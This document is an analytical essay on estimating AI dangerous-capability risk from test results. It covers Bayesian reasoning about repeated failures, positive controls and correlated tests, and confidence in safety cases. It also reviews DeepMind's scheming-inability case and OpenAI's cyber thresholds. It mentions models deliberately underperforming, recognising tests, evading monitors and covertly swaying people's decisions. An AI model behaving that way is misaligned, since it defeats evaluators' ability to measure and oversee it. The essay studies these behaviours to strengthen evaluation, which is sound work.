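| 50 | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited | 2.4% | 12.2% |

The probability of capability never falls below 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4 percent, because a capable model with inadequate elicitation fails every time, so failures are no evidence against that possibility. The first ten failures lower the probability by more than ten percentage points, but the fifty-first lowers it by about 0.01 points. After 50 failures, the probability is about 2.5 percent. Of that, 2.4 points are epistemic uncertainty about whether the elicitation was adequate, and 0.1 is the chance that a capable, properly elicited model was unlucky.

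Now suppose the testers, having reached that limit, use the same elicitation on five easy tasks. With adequate elicitation the model should solve each one half the time, and otherwise 5 percent of the time, whether or not it has the dangerous ability. It fails all five. The chance of this is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent, if elicitation is adequate and 0.95^5, or about 77 percent, if it is not. The probability of dangerous capability is now

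0.02 × 0.774 / (0.10 × 0.774 + 0.72 × 0.031) ≈ 15.5 percent

The model has failed every test, yet the testers' confidence that it lacks the dangerous ability has fallen from 97.6 to 84.5 percent. The probability of inadequate elicitation has risen to 77 percent, so the failures are probably very weak evidence that the ability is absent. The testers now put the probability that the model has the ability at 15.5 percent, close to their original 20 percent.

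Other results on the easy tasks would have had very different effects:

| Easy tasks solved | Chance of this result | Dangerous capability, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 28% | 0.2% |
| 3 or more | 44% | 0.01% or less |

The figures in the last column, weighted by the chance of each result, average 2.4 percent, the same as before the easy tasks. When testers update by Bayes' rule, this average stays the same for any test, so they cannot expect in advance that a test will lower their confidence, although a particular result may. The easy tasks were worth running despite the unwelcome result, because without them the testers would have reported 97.6 percent confidence whether or not their elicitation worked.

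### When favourable evidence reduces confidence

In the example, failures at the dangerous task never reduced confidence, because an incapable model always fails it. This reasoning does not apply when the claim is only that some event is rare. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studied the claim that a safety system, which acts only when something demands it, fails on at most one demand in 1,000.

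Littlewood and Wright's argument had two lines of evidence. Testers had run the system many times without seeing a failure, and verifiers had proved that it met its specification. The tests could mislead if the oracle, which judges each outcome, was wrong, and the proof could mislead if the specification was wrong. An expert might also think that the two errors tend to occur together. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification.

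They then searched by computer for starting beliefs under which tests without a failure would reduce confidence. In one case, an expert's confidence in the claim fell from 99.6 percent before testing to 66.8 percent after 17,921 tests without a failure.

The expert's other beliefs explain why. If the specification was correct, the expert expected the system to fail about once in 2,500 demands. That rate is well within the claimed limit, but it would normally produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. A correct oracle was therefore unlikely to report no failures, while a wrong one was certain to, so the probability that the oracle was wrong rose from 0.6 to 47 percent. Confidence in the system fell too, because the expert thought that a wrong oracle often goes with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification with an unreliable system. In this model, even one reported failure would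 have proved that the oracle was correct.

Adding a second line of evidence can also reduce confidence. In another of their examples, with 10,006 tests, the proof and the tests each raised confidence on their own, but together they gave less confidence than the tests alone.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| Tests without failure | 99.96% |
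| Both | 96.7% |

This expert thought very few systems are free of faults, so a system would rarely pass verification against a correct specification, whereas it would always pass against a wrong one. Adding the successful proof to the tests therefore raised the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04 to 3.7 percent. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding helpful tests to a helpful proof reduced confidence, and they conjecture that none exists in their model.

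They took no position on how often real experts hold beliefs that lead to such results. They thought some of the beliefs in the examples were unrealistic, such as near certainty that the specification was correct, and their cautious assumptions may have exaggerated the effect. Under more ordinary beliefs, a second line of evidence helped. In one case, the proof and the tests each left 12 percent doubt when used alone and 4.5 percent when used together, but an assessor who treated the two doubts as independent and multiplied them would have reported only 1.4 percent.

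Littlewood and Wright also proved that, in their model, failure-free tests can never reduce confidence that a system is perfect, because a perfect system always passes. The equivalent claim for AI is that a model cannot do a task at all, which is why the fifty failures in the first example could not reduce confidence. But a run of failures can reduce confidence in a claim that the model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the developer expects about one success in 2,500 attempts and sees none in 18,000, there is reason to check the scoring.

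### The lowest confidence the evidence allows

These calculations need a starting probability for every possibility, and assessors can seldom justify so many. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, assessors state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 75 percent confidence that a system meets its design target. They then find, among all the sets of starting probabilities that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after testing.

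Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply the method to a system that has to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Before testing, an assessor is 75 percent confident that it meets a stricter design target of one failure in 100,000. If the tests are independent, the most pessimistic possibility that fits this belief is a 75 percent chance that the system only just meets the target and a 25 percent chance that it only just misses the required limit. After n tests without failure, the lowest possible confidence is

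0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

This rises towards certainty, because a system that misses the limit is less likely to keep passing than one that meets the target.

Salako and Zhao then allow for tests that may not be independent. In the extreme case, every test gives the same result as the one before. A system that only just misses the limit would then pass the first test with probability 0.9999 and, if it did, would pass all the others. The tests might also be unusually easy, or a faulty oracle might miss failures. If the assessor sees a 5 percent chance of such positive correlation, then in the most pessimistic case all of that 5 percent falls on a system that misses the limit.

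The table shows the lowest possible confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The last column assumes 75 percent confidence that the system has no faults, instead of the belief about the design target.

| Tests without failure | Independent tests | 5% doubt about independence | 5% doubt, system may be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
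| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 85% | 94% |
| 500,000 | Nearly 100% | 9% | 94% |

With the 5 percent doubt, confidence in the system that may have faults peaks at about 90 percent and then falls. Even a system that just meets the design target has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 500,000 independent tests. After that many passes, correlation between the tests is a much better explanation for the clean record. If the system may be perfect, perfection would explain any number of passes, so confidence levels off instead of falling. Confidence levelled off in the worked AI example for the same reason.

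*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), by the same researchers, proves that the lowest confidence eventually falls towards zero if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation between tests and none to the software being perfect. Doubts about negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, have almost no effect on the result when no test fails.

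The conditions for this fall are therefore easy to meet, but that doesn't mean falls in confidence are common. The calculation gives the least confidence that the stated beliefs permit, and a reasonable assessor may have more. In the table, the fall begins only after about 36,000 tests without a failure, and it would begin after about 54,000 if the doubt about independence were 1 percent instead of 5 percent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation as an assessor specifies more of the starting probabilities.

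A few failures can support more confidence than none. Salako and Zhao consider a fleet of self-driving cars that should cause at most one fatal event in 100 million miles. If the fleet never has such an event, doubts about independence eventually reduce the lowest confidence, as in the table. If it has a few isolated fatal events among enough safe miles, that confidence can approach certainty, because the mix of outcomes is evidence against perfect correlation. Each additional failure requires many more safe miles, and consecutive failures require even more.

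The method is also easy to misapply. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the most pessimistic starting probabilities depend on the question. The ones that give the lowest confidence in a limit may differ from the ones that give the highest expected failure rate. An assessor who reuses one question's probabilities for another will get an answer that is too optimistic.

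For AI tests, levelling off is probably the more practical concern. A clean record becomes suspicious only when it is long enough that even an acceptable model should have succeeded at least once. Few teams can run hundreds of thousands of trials on a long task, but many can run fifty, and in the worked example further failures beyond that point added almost no confidence.

### Where the testing effort goes

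A developer also has to choose which abilities to test as AI models improve. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this choice. It assumes that dangerous capabilities can be ranked on a single scale and that an AI model has every ability up to its true level. Each test has some chance of detecting an ability at its own level and never detects one that the AI model lacks. The estimated danger is the highest level that any test has detected.

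The sensitivity r(u) measures how intensively the tests cover level u. If a model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that no test detects the crossing is

exp(−the integral of r(u) from y* to y)

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and danger rising by one level per period. Sensitivity is constant in two of their cases and drops at level 6 in the other two, perhaps because the evaluators could not afford to build harder tests.

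| Sensitivity | Chance of missing the crossing by level 10 | Average delay if detected (periods) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 |

Quadrupling a constant sensitivity cuts the average delay only to a third, but it greatly reduces the chance of missing the crossing altogether. The average delay can be misleading on its own because it excludes undetected crossings. When a sensitivity of 2 drops at level 6, the average delay is about as short as when it stays at 2, but the tests miss the crossing 9 percent of the time.

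The estimate of danger is also too low on average, a gap that Bova and colleagues call bias. With a constant sensitivity k, the gap soon settles at about 1/k levels, which is half a level when k is 2 and two levels when k is 0.5. If the sensitivity drops at level 6, the gap starts to grow quickly at that level.

The formula counts only sensitivity above the threshold. Ten times as many tests below level 5 would improve the estimate for weaker models but would not improve the chance of detecting the crossing. Tests that cover only very high levels give no warning as a model approaches the threshold and can miss a model that has just crossed it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests near the level that current models seem to have reached and tests for more severe dangers.

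In this model, extra tests above the threshold always help because each adds an independent chance of detection. This no longer holds if the tests may share a flaw. If there is a 10 percent chance that every test uses an elicitation method that does not work, the chance of missing the crossing is at least 10 percent, even with a sensitivity of 2 throughout. The model also leaves out deliberate underperformance, although Bova and colleagues mention it as a reason sensitivity might fall at higher levels.

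Bova and colleagues' model describes how well tests raise the lower bound on what an AI system can do. They leave for future work the problem of estimating what a system cannot do, and they do not claim to know how sensitive any real set of tests is. Their numbers can be used to compare testing choices, but not to estimate how likely current evaluators are to miss a dangerous system.

### Why further AI tests may add little

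AI tests can easily share a flaw. A developer may run ten sets of hacking puzzles with the same agent software, token budget and prompt writer. If the software handles some tool badly, all ten scores may be too low.

Tests can also share a mistaken idea of what to look for. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. It traces the failures to the requirements themselves, and often to the hazard analysis behind them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not properly dealt with what a single faulty sensor could do. More tests against the same requirements would probably have found nothing wrong. Similarly, an AI developer who tests only for the threat from a hacker working alone could collect any number of reassuring results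 and still miss the threat from a hacker working with an expert.

A model usually scores higher on test items whose answers have leaked into its training data. A leak on the dangerous task makes a failure more convincing, since the model failed even with help, but leaks on the easy tasks can hide inadequate elicitation. Suppose the answers to the five easy tasks had leaked, and the model could recall each one half the time even with inadequate elicitation. It would then solve each task half the time whether or not the elicitation was adequate, so the results would carry no information, and the probability of dangerous capability would stay at 2.4 percent whatever the score.

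Running more tests can also create false confidence if testers leave out some of the results. Suppose testers run batches of 30 trials and report the first batch with no successes. The usual calculation from 30 failures puts the upper limit on the success rate at 9.5 percent per attempt. If the true rate is 10 percent, a single batch will have no successes about 4 percent of the time, within the 5 percent error the method allows. But testers who may run up to ten batches will get such a batch about 35 percent of the time. The error comes from leaving out the batches that contained successes. Stopping early is harmless in a Bayesian calculation that includes every trial.

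Developers may do this without meaning to mislead anyone. After a success, they may train the model to stop producing that behaviour and run the same tasks again. Salako and Zhao describe a similar practice for nuclear protection systems, in which engineers repair the system after a failure and begin a new series of tests. The new series is valid evidence about the repaired system if it uses newly drawn demands. If a developer retrains a model on the same tasks that exposed the behaviour, a second run with no successes may show only that the model has learned not to do those tasks. Bova and colleagues describe a less innocent version, in which a developer dismisses an early warning as a false alarm and designs new tests to justify the dismissal.

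Further failures also add little if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

### New methods and independent teams

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways in which evidence can defeat a safety argument. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as a single success at the dangerous task would. An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true but shows that the evidence for it is inadequate, as the five failures at easy tasks did. Another trial with the same elicitation can only produce a rebutting defeater. After fifty trials, testers will usually learn more by looking for reasons those trials might be uninformative than by running another.

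A new elicitation method can do this, because it may work where the old one did not. Suppose that the testers in the worked example give half of their fifty trials to a second team. Each team has a 10 percent chance of using inadequate elicitation, independently of the other. If the model is capable, the chance that one team sees 25 failures is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9^25 ≈ 0.165

If the model is capable, the probability that both teams see only failures is therefore about 0.165², or 0.027. If they do, the probability that the model is capable falls to 0.2 × 0.027 / (0.2 × 0.027 + 0.8), or about 0.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent when a single team runs all fifty trials. With unlimited trials, two independent teams could lower it to about 0.25 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for one team.

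The gain shrinks if the teams tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that when one team's elicitation is inadequate, there is a 50 percent chance that the other team's is too. Fifty trials divided between them would then leave a probability of about 1.5 percent. Two teams that use the same published software and learned from the same tutorials may be closer to this case, even if they work for different organisations. A team that builds its own tools, or that can fine-tune the model when the developer's team only wrote prompts, should add more confidence.

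According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers of critical systems require the people who verify a system to be technically and organisationally independent of its developers, to a degree that depends on how critical the system is. Organisational independence makes testers less likely to explain away an unwelcome result. It helps less with technical mistakes that both teams would make anyway, so a developer who hires an outside team should also ask it to use different methods.

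### Positive controls

The five easy tasks were a positive control, which is a test that should give a positive result if the method works. A laboratory that tests a patient's blood for a virus may also test a sample known to contain the virus. If that sample comes out negative, the laboratory stops trusting the patient's negative result. For a capability test, the control can be a task the model should be able to solve or, as in the experiments with password-locked models, a hidden ability that researchers have planted.

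With only five tasks, a control sometimes gives a false alarm. In the worked example, adequate elicitation would produce five failures about 3 percent of the time. If the testers instead used twenty easy tasks and required at least four successes, adequate elicitation would fall short about 0.1 percent of the time, and inadequate elicitation would pass about 1.6 percent of the time. Twenty easy tasks may cost much less than twenty more attempts at a long, difficult one, and here they would be far more informative.

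Controls are informative only if they fail for the same reasons as the test of the dangerous capability. If that test requires an agent to keep track of its work for twenty hours, a five-minute puzzle cannot show whether the software allows this. A better control might be a harmless project of similar length that uses the same tools. Testers can also plant a known flaw in a practice network and check that the agent can find and report it. The scoring needs a control too, such as a correct solution written by a person, which the scoring program should accept.

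Even a good control leaves some doubt about whether its result carries over to the dangerous task. Suppose that the model passes the control, but there is still a 3 percent chance that the elicitation is inadequate for the dangerous task. With an unlimited number of failures, the probability of capability could then fall to

0.2 × 0.03 / (0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8) ≈ 0.7 percent

but no lower. Part of that 3 percent might be the possibility that the model deliberately fails only the dangerous tasks, since such a model would pass every easy control. A planted ability is a better control for this, though only if the model hides it in the same way as it would hide a real one.

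Whether 0.7 percent is low enough depends on the possible harm. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that testing alone is sufficient only for everyday risks. More serious risks also require an understanding of how the system works inside, which they consider infeasible for current AI. They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler systems that can block its harmful actions and that engineers can assure by conventional means. These systems limit what a model can do in one use, but they provide no evidence that the model is incapable of the harmful actions.

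## How developers and reviewers use the evidence to decide

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though they still have doubts about its tests. A safety case helps by showing which steps in its argument rest on measurement and which rest on judgement.

### From test scores to a claim of inability

Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks treats conventional and novel attacks separately. For conventional attacks, it calls for testing at least the easiest risk models, on the grounds that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Testers can have people attempt hacking puzzles with the model's help, or have the model attempt them as an agent. Testing the model as an agent matters even when the worry is about human attackers, because someone with technical skills could build an agent that achieves more than they could by chatting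 with the model.

The table lists what the developer has to show at each step and how far the support for it rests on judgement.

| Step | What the developer has to show | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The chosen attacks include the easiest dangerous ones | Earlier risk studies and outside experts (judgement) |
| Proxy task | A model that fails the puzzles could not help with the real attack | Experiments or expert estimates (partly judgement) |
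| Dangerous score | The score separates a non-expert from an apprentice | Tests on people or expert estimates (partly judgement) |
| Test setting | The settings cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Expert input (judgement) |
| Result | Performance with the model stays below the dangerous score | Test results, ideally with an independent check (measurement) |
| Elicitation | The tests drew out as much ability as the attacker could | Records of prompts, tools and fine-tuning, compared with published methods (partly judgement) |
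| Completeness | Nothing else about the tasks or the elicitation makes the result misleading | None (assumption) |

The template gives no evidence for the two claims combined in the last row. One is that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks. The other is that elicitation can fall short in only two important ways, through inadequate effort by the testers or deliberate underperformance by the model.

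Whether a model passes can depend on experts' estimate of how well an apprentice would do, even when the model's measured result stays the same. Suppose non-experts using the model solve 9 of 40 puzzles, and experts estimate that an apprentice would solve 14. The model passes because 9 is below 14. If an experiment then shows that real apprentices solve only 8, the same result exceeds the threshold and the model fails. Such experiments have problems too, since volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and they recommend outside checks on task selection.

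Starting with the easiest attacks also assumes that the same attacks are easy for people and models. METR's results give some reason to doubt this, since tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

Developers may be unable to test for novel attacks in advance, because nobody knows what they would involve. Under the template, the developer instead watches for them after release, updates the safety case and takes the model offline if necessary. This part of the argument concerns how well the developer can respond, so it does not bound what the model can do. It also offers little protection once the developer has published the model's weights, because other people will have copies.

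### Combining confidence in the parts

The template treats each claim as true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggested that developers could instead assign each claim a probability and use these to work out a probability for the whole argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on part of the branch about novel attacks, using Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for addressing different doubts separately.

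The fragment claims that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. This claim has three parts: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five days, and the developer takes the model offline within one more. Each part needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is good enough. A final side-claim says that the three parts together establish the whole. That makes seven components, all of which have to hold. If they are independent, then

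confidence in the claim = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

With the same confidence p in every component, reaching 95 percent overall requires

p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

or 99.3 percent confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues also tried less demanding figures, including 60, 90 and 80 percent for the three parts, and confidence in the claim came to only about 20 percent. They expect 99.3 percent to be extremely difficult to reach for any of the components. A full safety case has many more of them, and with thirty, each would need about 99.8 percent.

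The independence assumption is doubtful. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and staff may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so a developer that is slow at one may be slow at all three. They also used a more cautious calculation, which subtracts the sum of the doubts about each component from 100 percent. This gives the lowest possible confidence, however the components are related. Confidence is highest when the components are all true or all false together.

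| Confidence in each of seven components | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 21% | 80% |
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.3% |

Dropping the independence assumption could therefore make a case acceptable when its components are each 95 percent certain, but only if nearly all the doubts come from a common cause. Multiplying the probabilities also penalises thorough developers, because writing down a previously hidden assumption adds another factor below 1 even though the system is no more dangerous than before.

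Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse lines of support could change the result. If two independent arguments support a component, the support fails only when both arguments do, so each would need only about 91.5 percent confidence to give the component about 99.3 percent (1 − 0.085²). But this benefit disappears quickly if the arguments share a weakness. If each of the seven components had a 1 percent chance of a flaw that undermined every argument for it, confidence in the claim could not exceed 0.99^7, or about 93 percent, however many arguments the developer added.

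Barrett and colleagues propose getting the starting figures from a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, with language models playing the experts. Other people can repeat this more easily than a meeting of human experts, but repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate.

A developer can also gain confidence by making a weaker claim. "This model poses no cyber risk" is much harder to support than "the chance that this model causes cyber damage above $1 billion is at most 1 percent". The 1 percent is a limit on the risk, separate from the developer's level of confidence that the claim is true. Decision-makers need both figures, because a claim of very low risk is of little use if the argument for it is probably wrong.

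Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are hard to obtain, but that trying to produce them can improve a safety case. The calculation seems more useful to developers for choosing which component to work on next than for deciding whether to release the model.

### An outside review of a published safety case

Assurance 2.0 involves checking whether an argument is sound before calculating confidence in it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., April 2026) reports such a check on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it in total, with limited input from Google DeepMind. Bloomfield, who helped develop Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the paper.

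The safety case is an argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Its first premise is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, such as knowing and using facts about its own deployment. Its second premise, supported by tests, is that the model lacks these abilities. This resembles hybrid analysis, because testers measure the two abilities separately and the safety case relies on a model of the task in which scheming requires both.

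The reviewers challenged that model of the task with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth. The safety case relied on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and one counterexample like CrowdStrike is enough to refute it. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and the two accidents do not show how often a deliberate saboteur would get past ordinary controls.

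The reviewers also counted the eleven tasks on situational awareness as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. If a model failed all eleven tasks, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the share of such tasks it could do would be 24 percent with eleven independent results, but 63 percent with three.

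The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests, one on covering tracks and one on evading a monitor, gave the safety case meaningful support. They read two others as weak evidence against it. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being noticed.

There were other reasons to doubt both sets of tests. The testers had taken no measures against the model deliberately underperforming. They mainly tested the model by itself, although a deployed system may also have tools, memory and information that other software puts in its prompt. Google DeepMind had already acknowledged some of the weaknesses, including that its comparisons with human performance were few and noisy.

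The reviewers rated the evidence by how well it distinguished each claim from its negation. They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and did not assign numerical probabilities because these would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Confirmation from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
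| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| Current models do not reliably show the behaviours in the awareness tests | Moderate |
| They lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

Both ratings fall from moderate to weak when the claim is about deployment rather than the tests, so the assumption that test results carry over to deployment accounts for much of the reviewers' doubt.

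The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision and said the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. Their findings are a good reason not to approve a deployment on this safety case alone, but little evidence of how Google DeepMind makes its decisions.

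The review took about three months. The safety case is claimed to remain valid for the model's immediate successors for only four months, so a review of that length would leave a developer about a month to use the result. Reviews can be faster if the developer supplies more information at the start. The reviewers say they spent effort working out possible routes to harm and writing a description of the system because they did not have Google DeepMind's versions.

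Outsiders can verify only what their access allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

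A sound safety case does not help if the decision-maker does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system. They think this is becoming less true as developers work faster and use AI to write documents that look coherent. They propose that decision-makers set out what they do and do not understand, and take tests of that understanding. They have designed such tests but not yet given them to anyone.

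### Decisions made before the tests

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, argues that safety cases for AI begin too late. It notes that in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and keep updating it until they retire the system. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, and tests for things like bird strikes are only one step in the argument. According to the paper, a typical AI safety case instead concludes that a model is safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it at release.

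Feakins and colleagues propose that the argument cover earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes less of its reasoning visible. For each hazard, the developer would record what it did to remove or reduce the danger, what risk remained and who accepted it. For example, a developer that could not remove every document containing weapons-related knowledge might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add a further safeguard because that training is imperfect, and then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

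They also criticise Goemans and colleagues' template for attaching evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks without arguing why the evidence is sufficient. The seven-component fragment supplies part of that argument.

Some of this dispute is about scope. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for release decisions, and expected safety cases for more capable systems to help with training decisions too. The comparison with aircraft also works better for safety in general than for a bound on capability. Aircraft engineers decide how strong a wing should be, but AI developers mostly do not decide how well a model can hack, because that ability can come with the general programming skill they are trying to improve.

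Development records can support an upper bound when the developer made a decision that limits the ability, as O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering their training data. They may also count against an argument that a model lacks an ability. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case noted that developers want their products to have some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness, so the developer is working toward abilities that would make its argument false. The finished model's test scores alone would not show this.

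### OpenAI's decisions on hacking ability

Release announcements usually contain much less argument than a safety case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, including High and the more serious Critical, and requires stronger safeguards at each. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, OpenAI described the model as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. It made the same judgement about GPT-5.2-Codex in the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*.

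OpenAI changed its approach with its next model, released in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but would treat it as High because it could not rule this out.

The security firm Irregular also tested the model. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model did well on narrow, clearly defined tasks but remained weak at planning over many steps and completed none of the longer attack scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Irregular described High as a cautious position that early-warning results, or "canary thresholds", can trigger. The failures on the scenarios are therefore compatible with OpenAI's decision, which concerned what the model might do under better conditions than those in Irregular's tests.

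On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

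ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency response team, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Such scores reflect the best performance observed, so they are much stronger evidence that a model has reached a threshold than that it is below one.

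Some judgements that a model is below a threshold have relied on other evidence. Google DeepMind's argument about scheming combined separate measurements, as hybrid analysis does. METR based its judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmark scores and the long-term trend because it did not trust its own probabilistic estimate, the time horizon.

Google DeepMind also uses alert thresholds as a buffer. According to the outside review, the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the dangerous level. The buffer has to cover both progress between tests and any capability the tests failed to elicit.

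### Why ruling out takes more evidence than ruling in

OpenAI defines the Critical level by what a model can do "with the right tools and access". One working combination of tools and access is enough to show that a model meets this definition, but to conclude that it doesn't, testers have to cover every combination an attacker might use.

A success can be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose that a capable model succeeds in half of all tests, and that an incapable one appears to succeed in one of every 1,000 because of a scoring mistake or a leaked answer. One success then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 500 (0.5/0.001), while one failure roughly halves them (0.5/0.999). Testers would need nine independent failures to cancel out one success.

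In practice they may need many more failures, because inadequate elicitation could cause all nine. A success, by contrast, shows that the elicitation worked at least once, and testers can check it directly by running the exploit again on a fresh copy of the target.

Showing that a model meets a demanding threshold still takes some work. Under OpenAI's definition, a model must be able to work without step-by-step human help, discovering new flaws in many heavily defended systems and building exploits for them. A perfect score at turning flaws into working attacks would not be enough, because the model might still be unable to find the flaws by itself. This may be why OpenAI wanted more evidence in August before it called Astra Critical. Testers can nevertheless demonstrate each part of the definition.

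### The cost of treating every doubt as a crossed threshold

In a wide range of cases, a developer can neither show that a model has a capability nor rule it out. Treating all of these cases as crossed thresholds is the cautious choice, but it has a downside. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that for GPT-5.3-Codex, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of requests.

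The precautions for Astra go further, and include stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of how it uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, which could slow, pause or stop tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may have to review a flagged action, while a task run through the API will stop. The safeguards will probably interrupt some defensive work, because a company looking for weaknesses in its own network may send the same requests as an attacker.

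If the choice is simply whether to apply a set of safeguards, the developer can compare costs. Let q be the probability that the model is over the threshold, L the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worthwhile on average when

q × L > C, or q > C/L

In the earlier worked example, even an unlimited number of failures left a 2.4 percent chance that the model was capable. If L is 100 times C, safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent, so the developer should apply them, even though they would turn out to be unnecessary about 41 times in 42. If L is only 20 times C, safeguards are worthwhile only above 5 percent, so the developer can reasonably go without them.

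Failing to rule out a capability is therefore not enough to settle the decision. No test record reduces q to zero, so a developer who treated a model as over the threshold whenever any doubt remained would have to apply the strictest safeguards to every model. Users and regulators could then no longer tell from the label which models are more dangerous. OpenAI avoided some of this confusion by saying whether it had found a capability or only failed to rule it out. A developer can also match the safeguards to the size of q, for example by rerouting suspicious requests when q is small and restricting access when it is larger.

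Estimating L and C is difficult, and developers may not be the best people to do it. They lose sales when safeguards annoy customers, but most of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on other people. Goemans and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk outside their template for a related reason. Setting it means weighing a system's risks against its benefits, and no test of the model can settle that.
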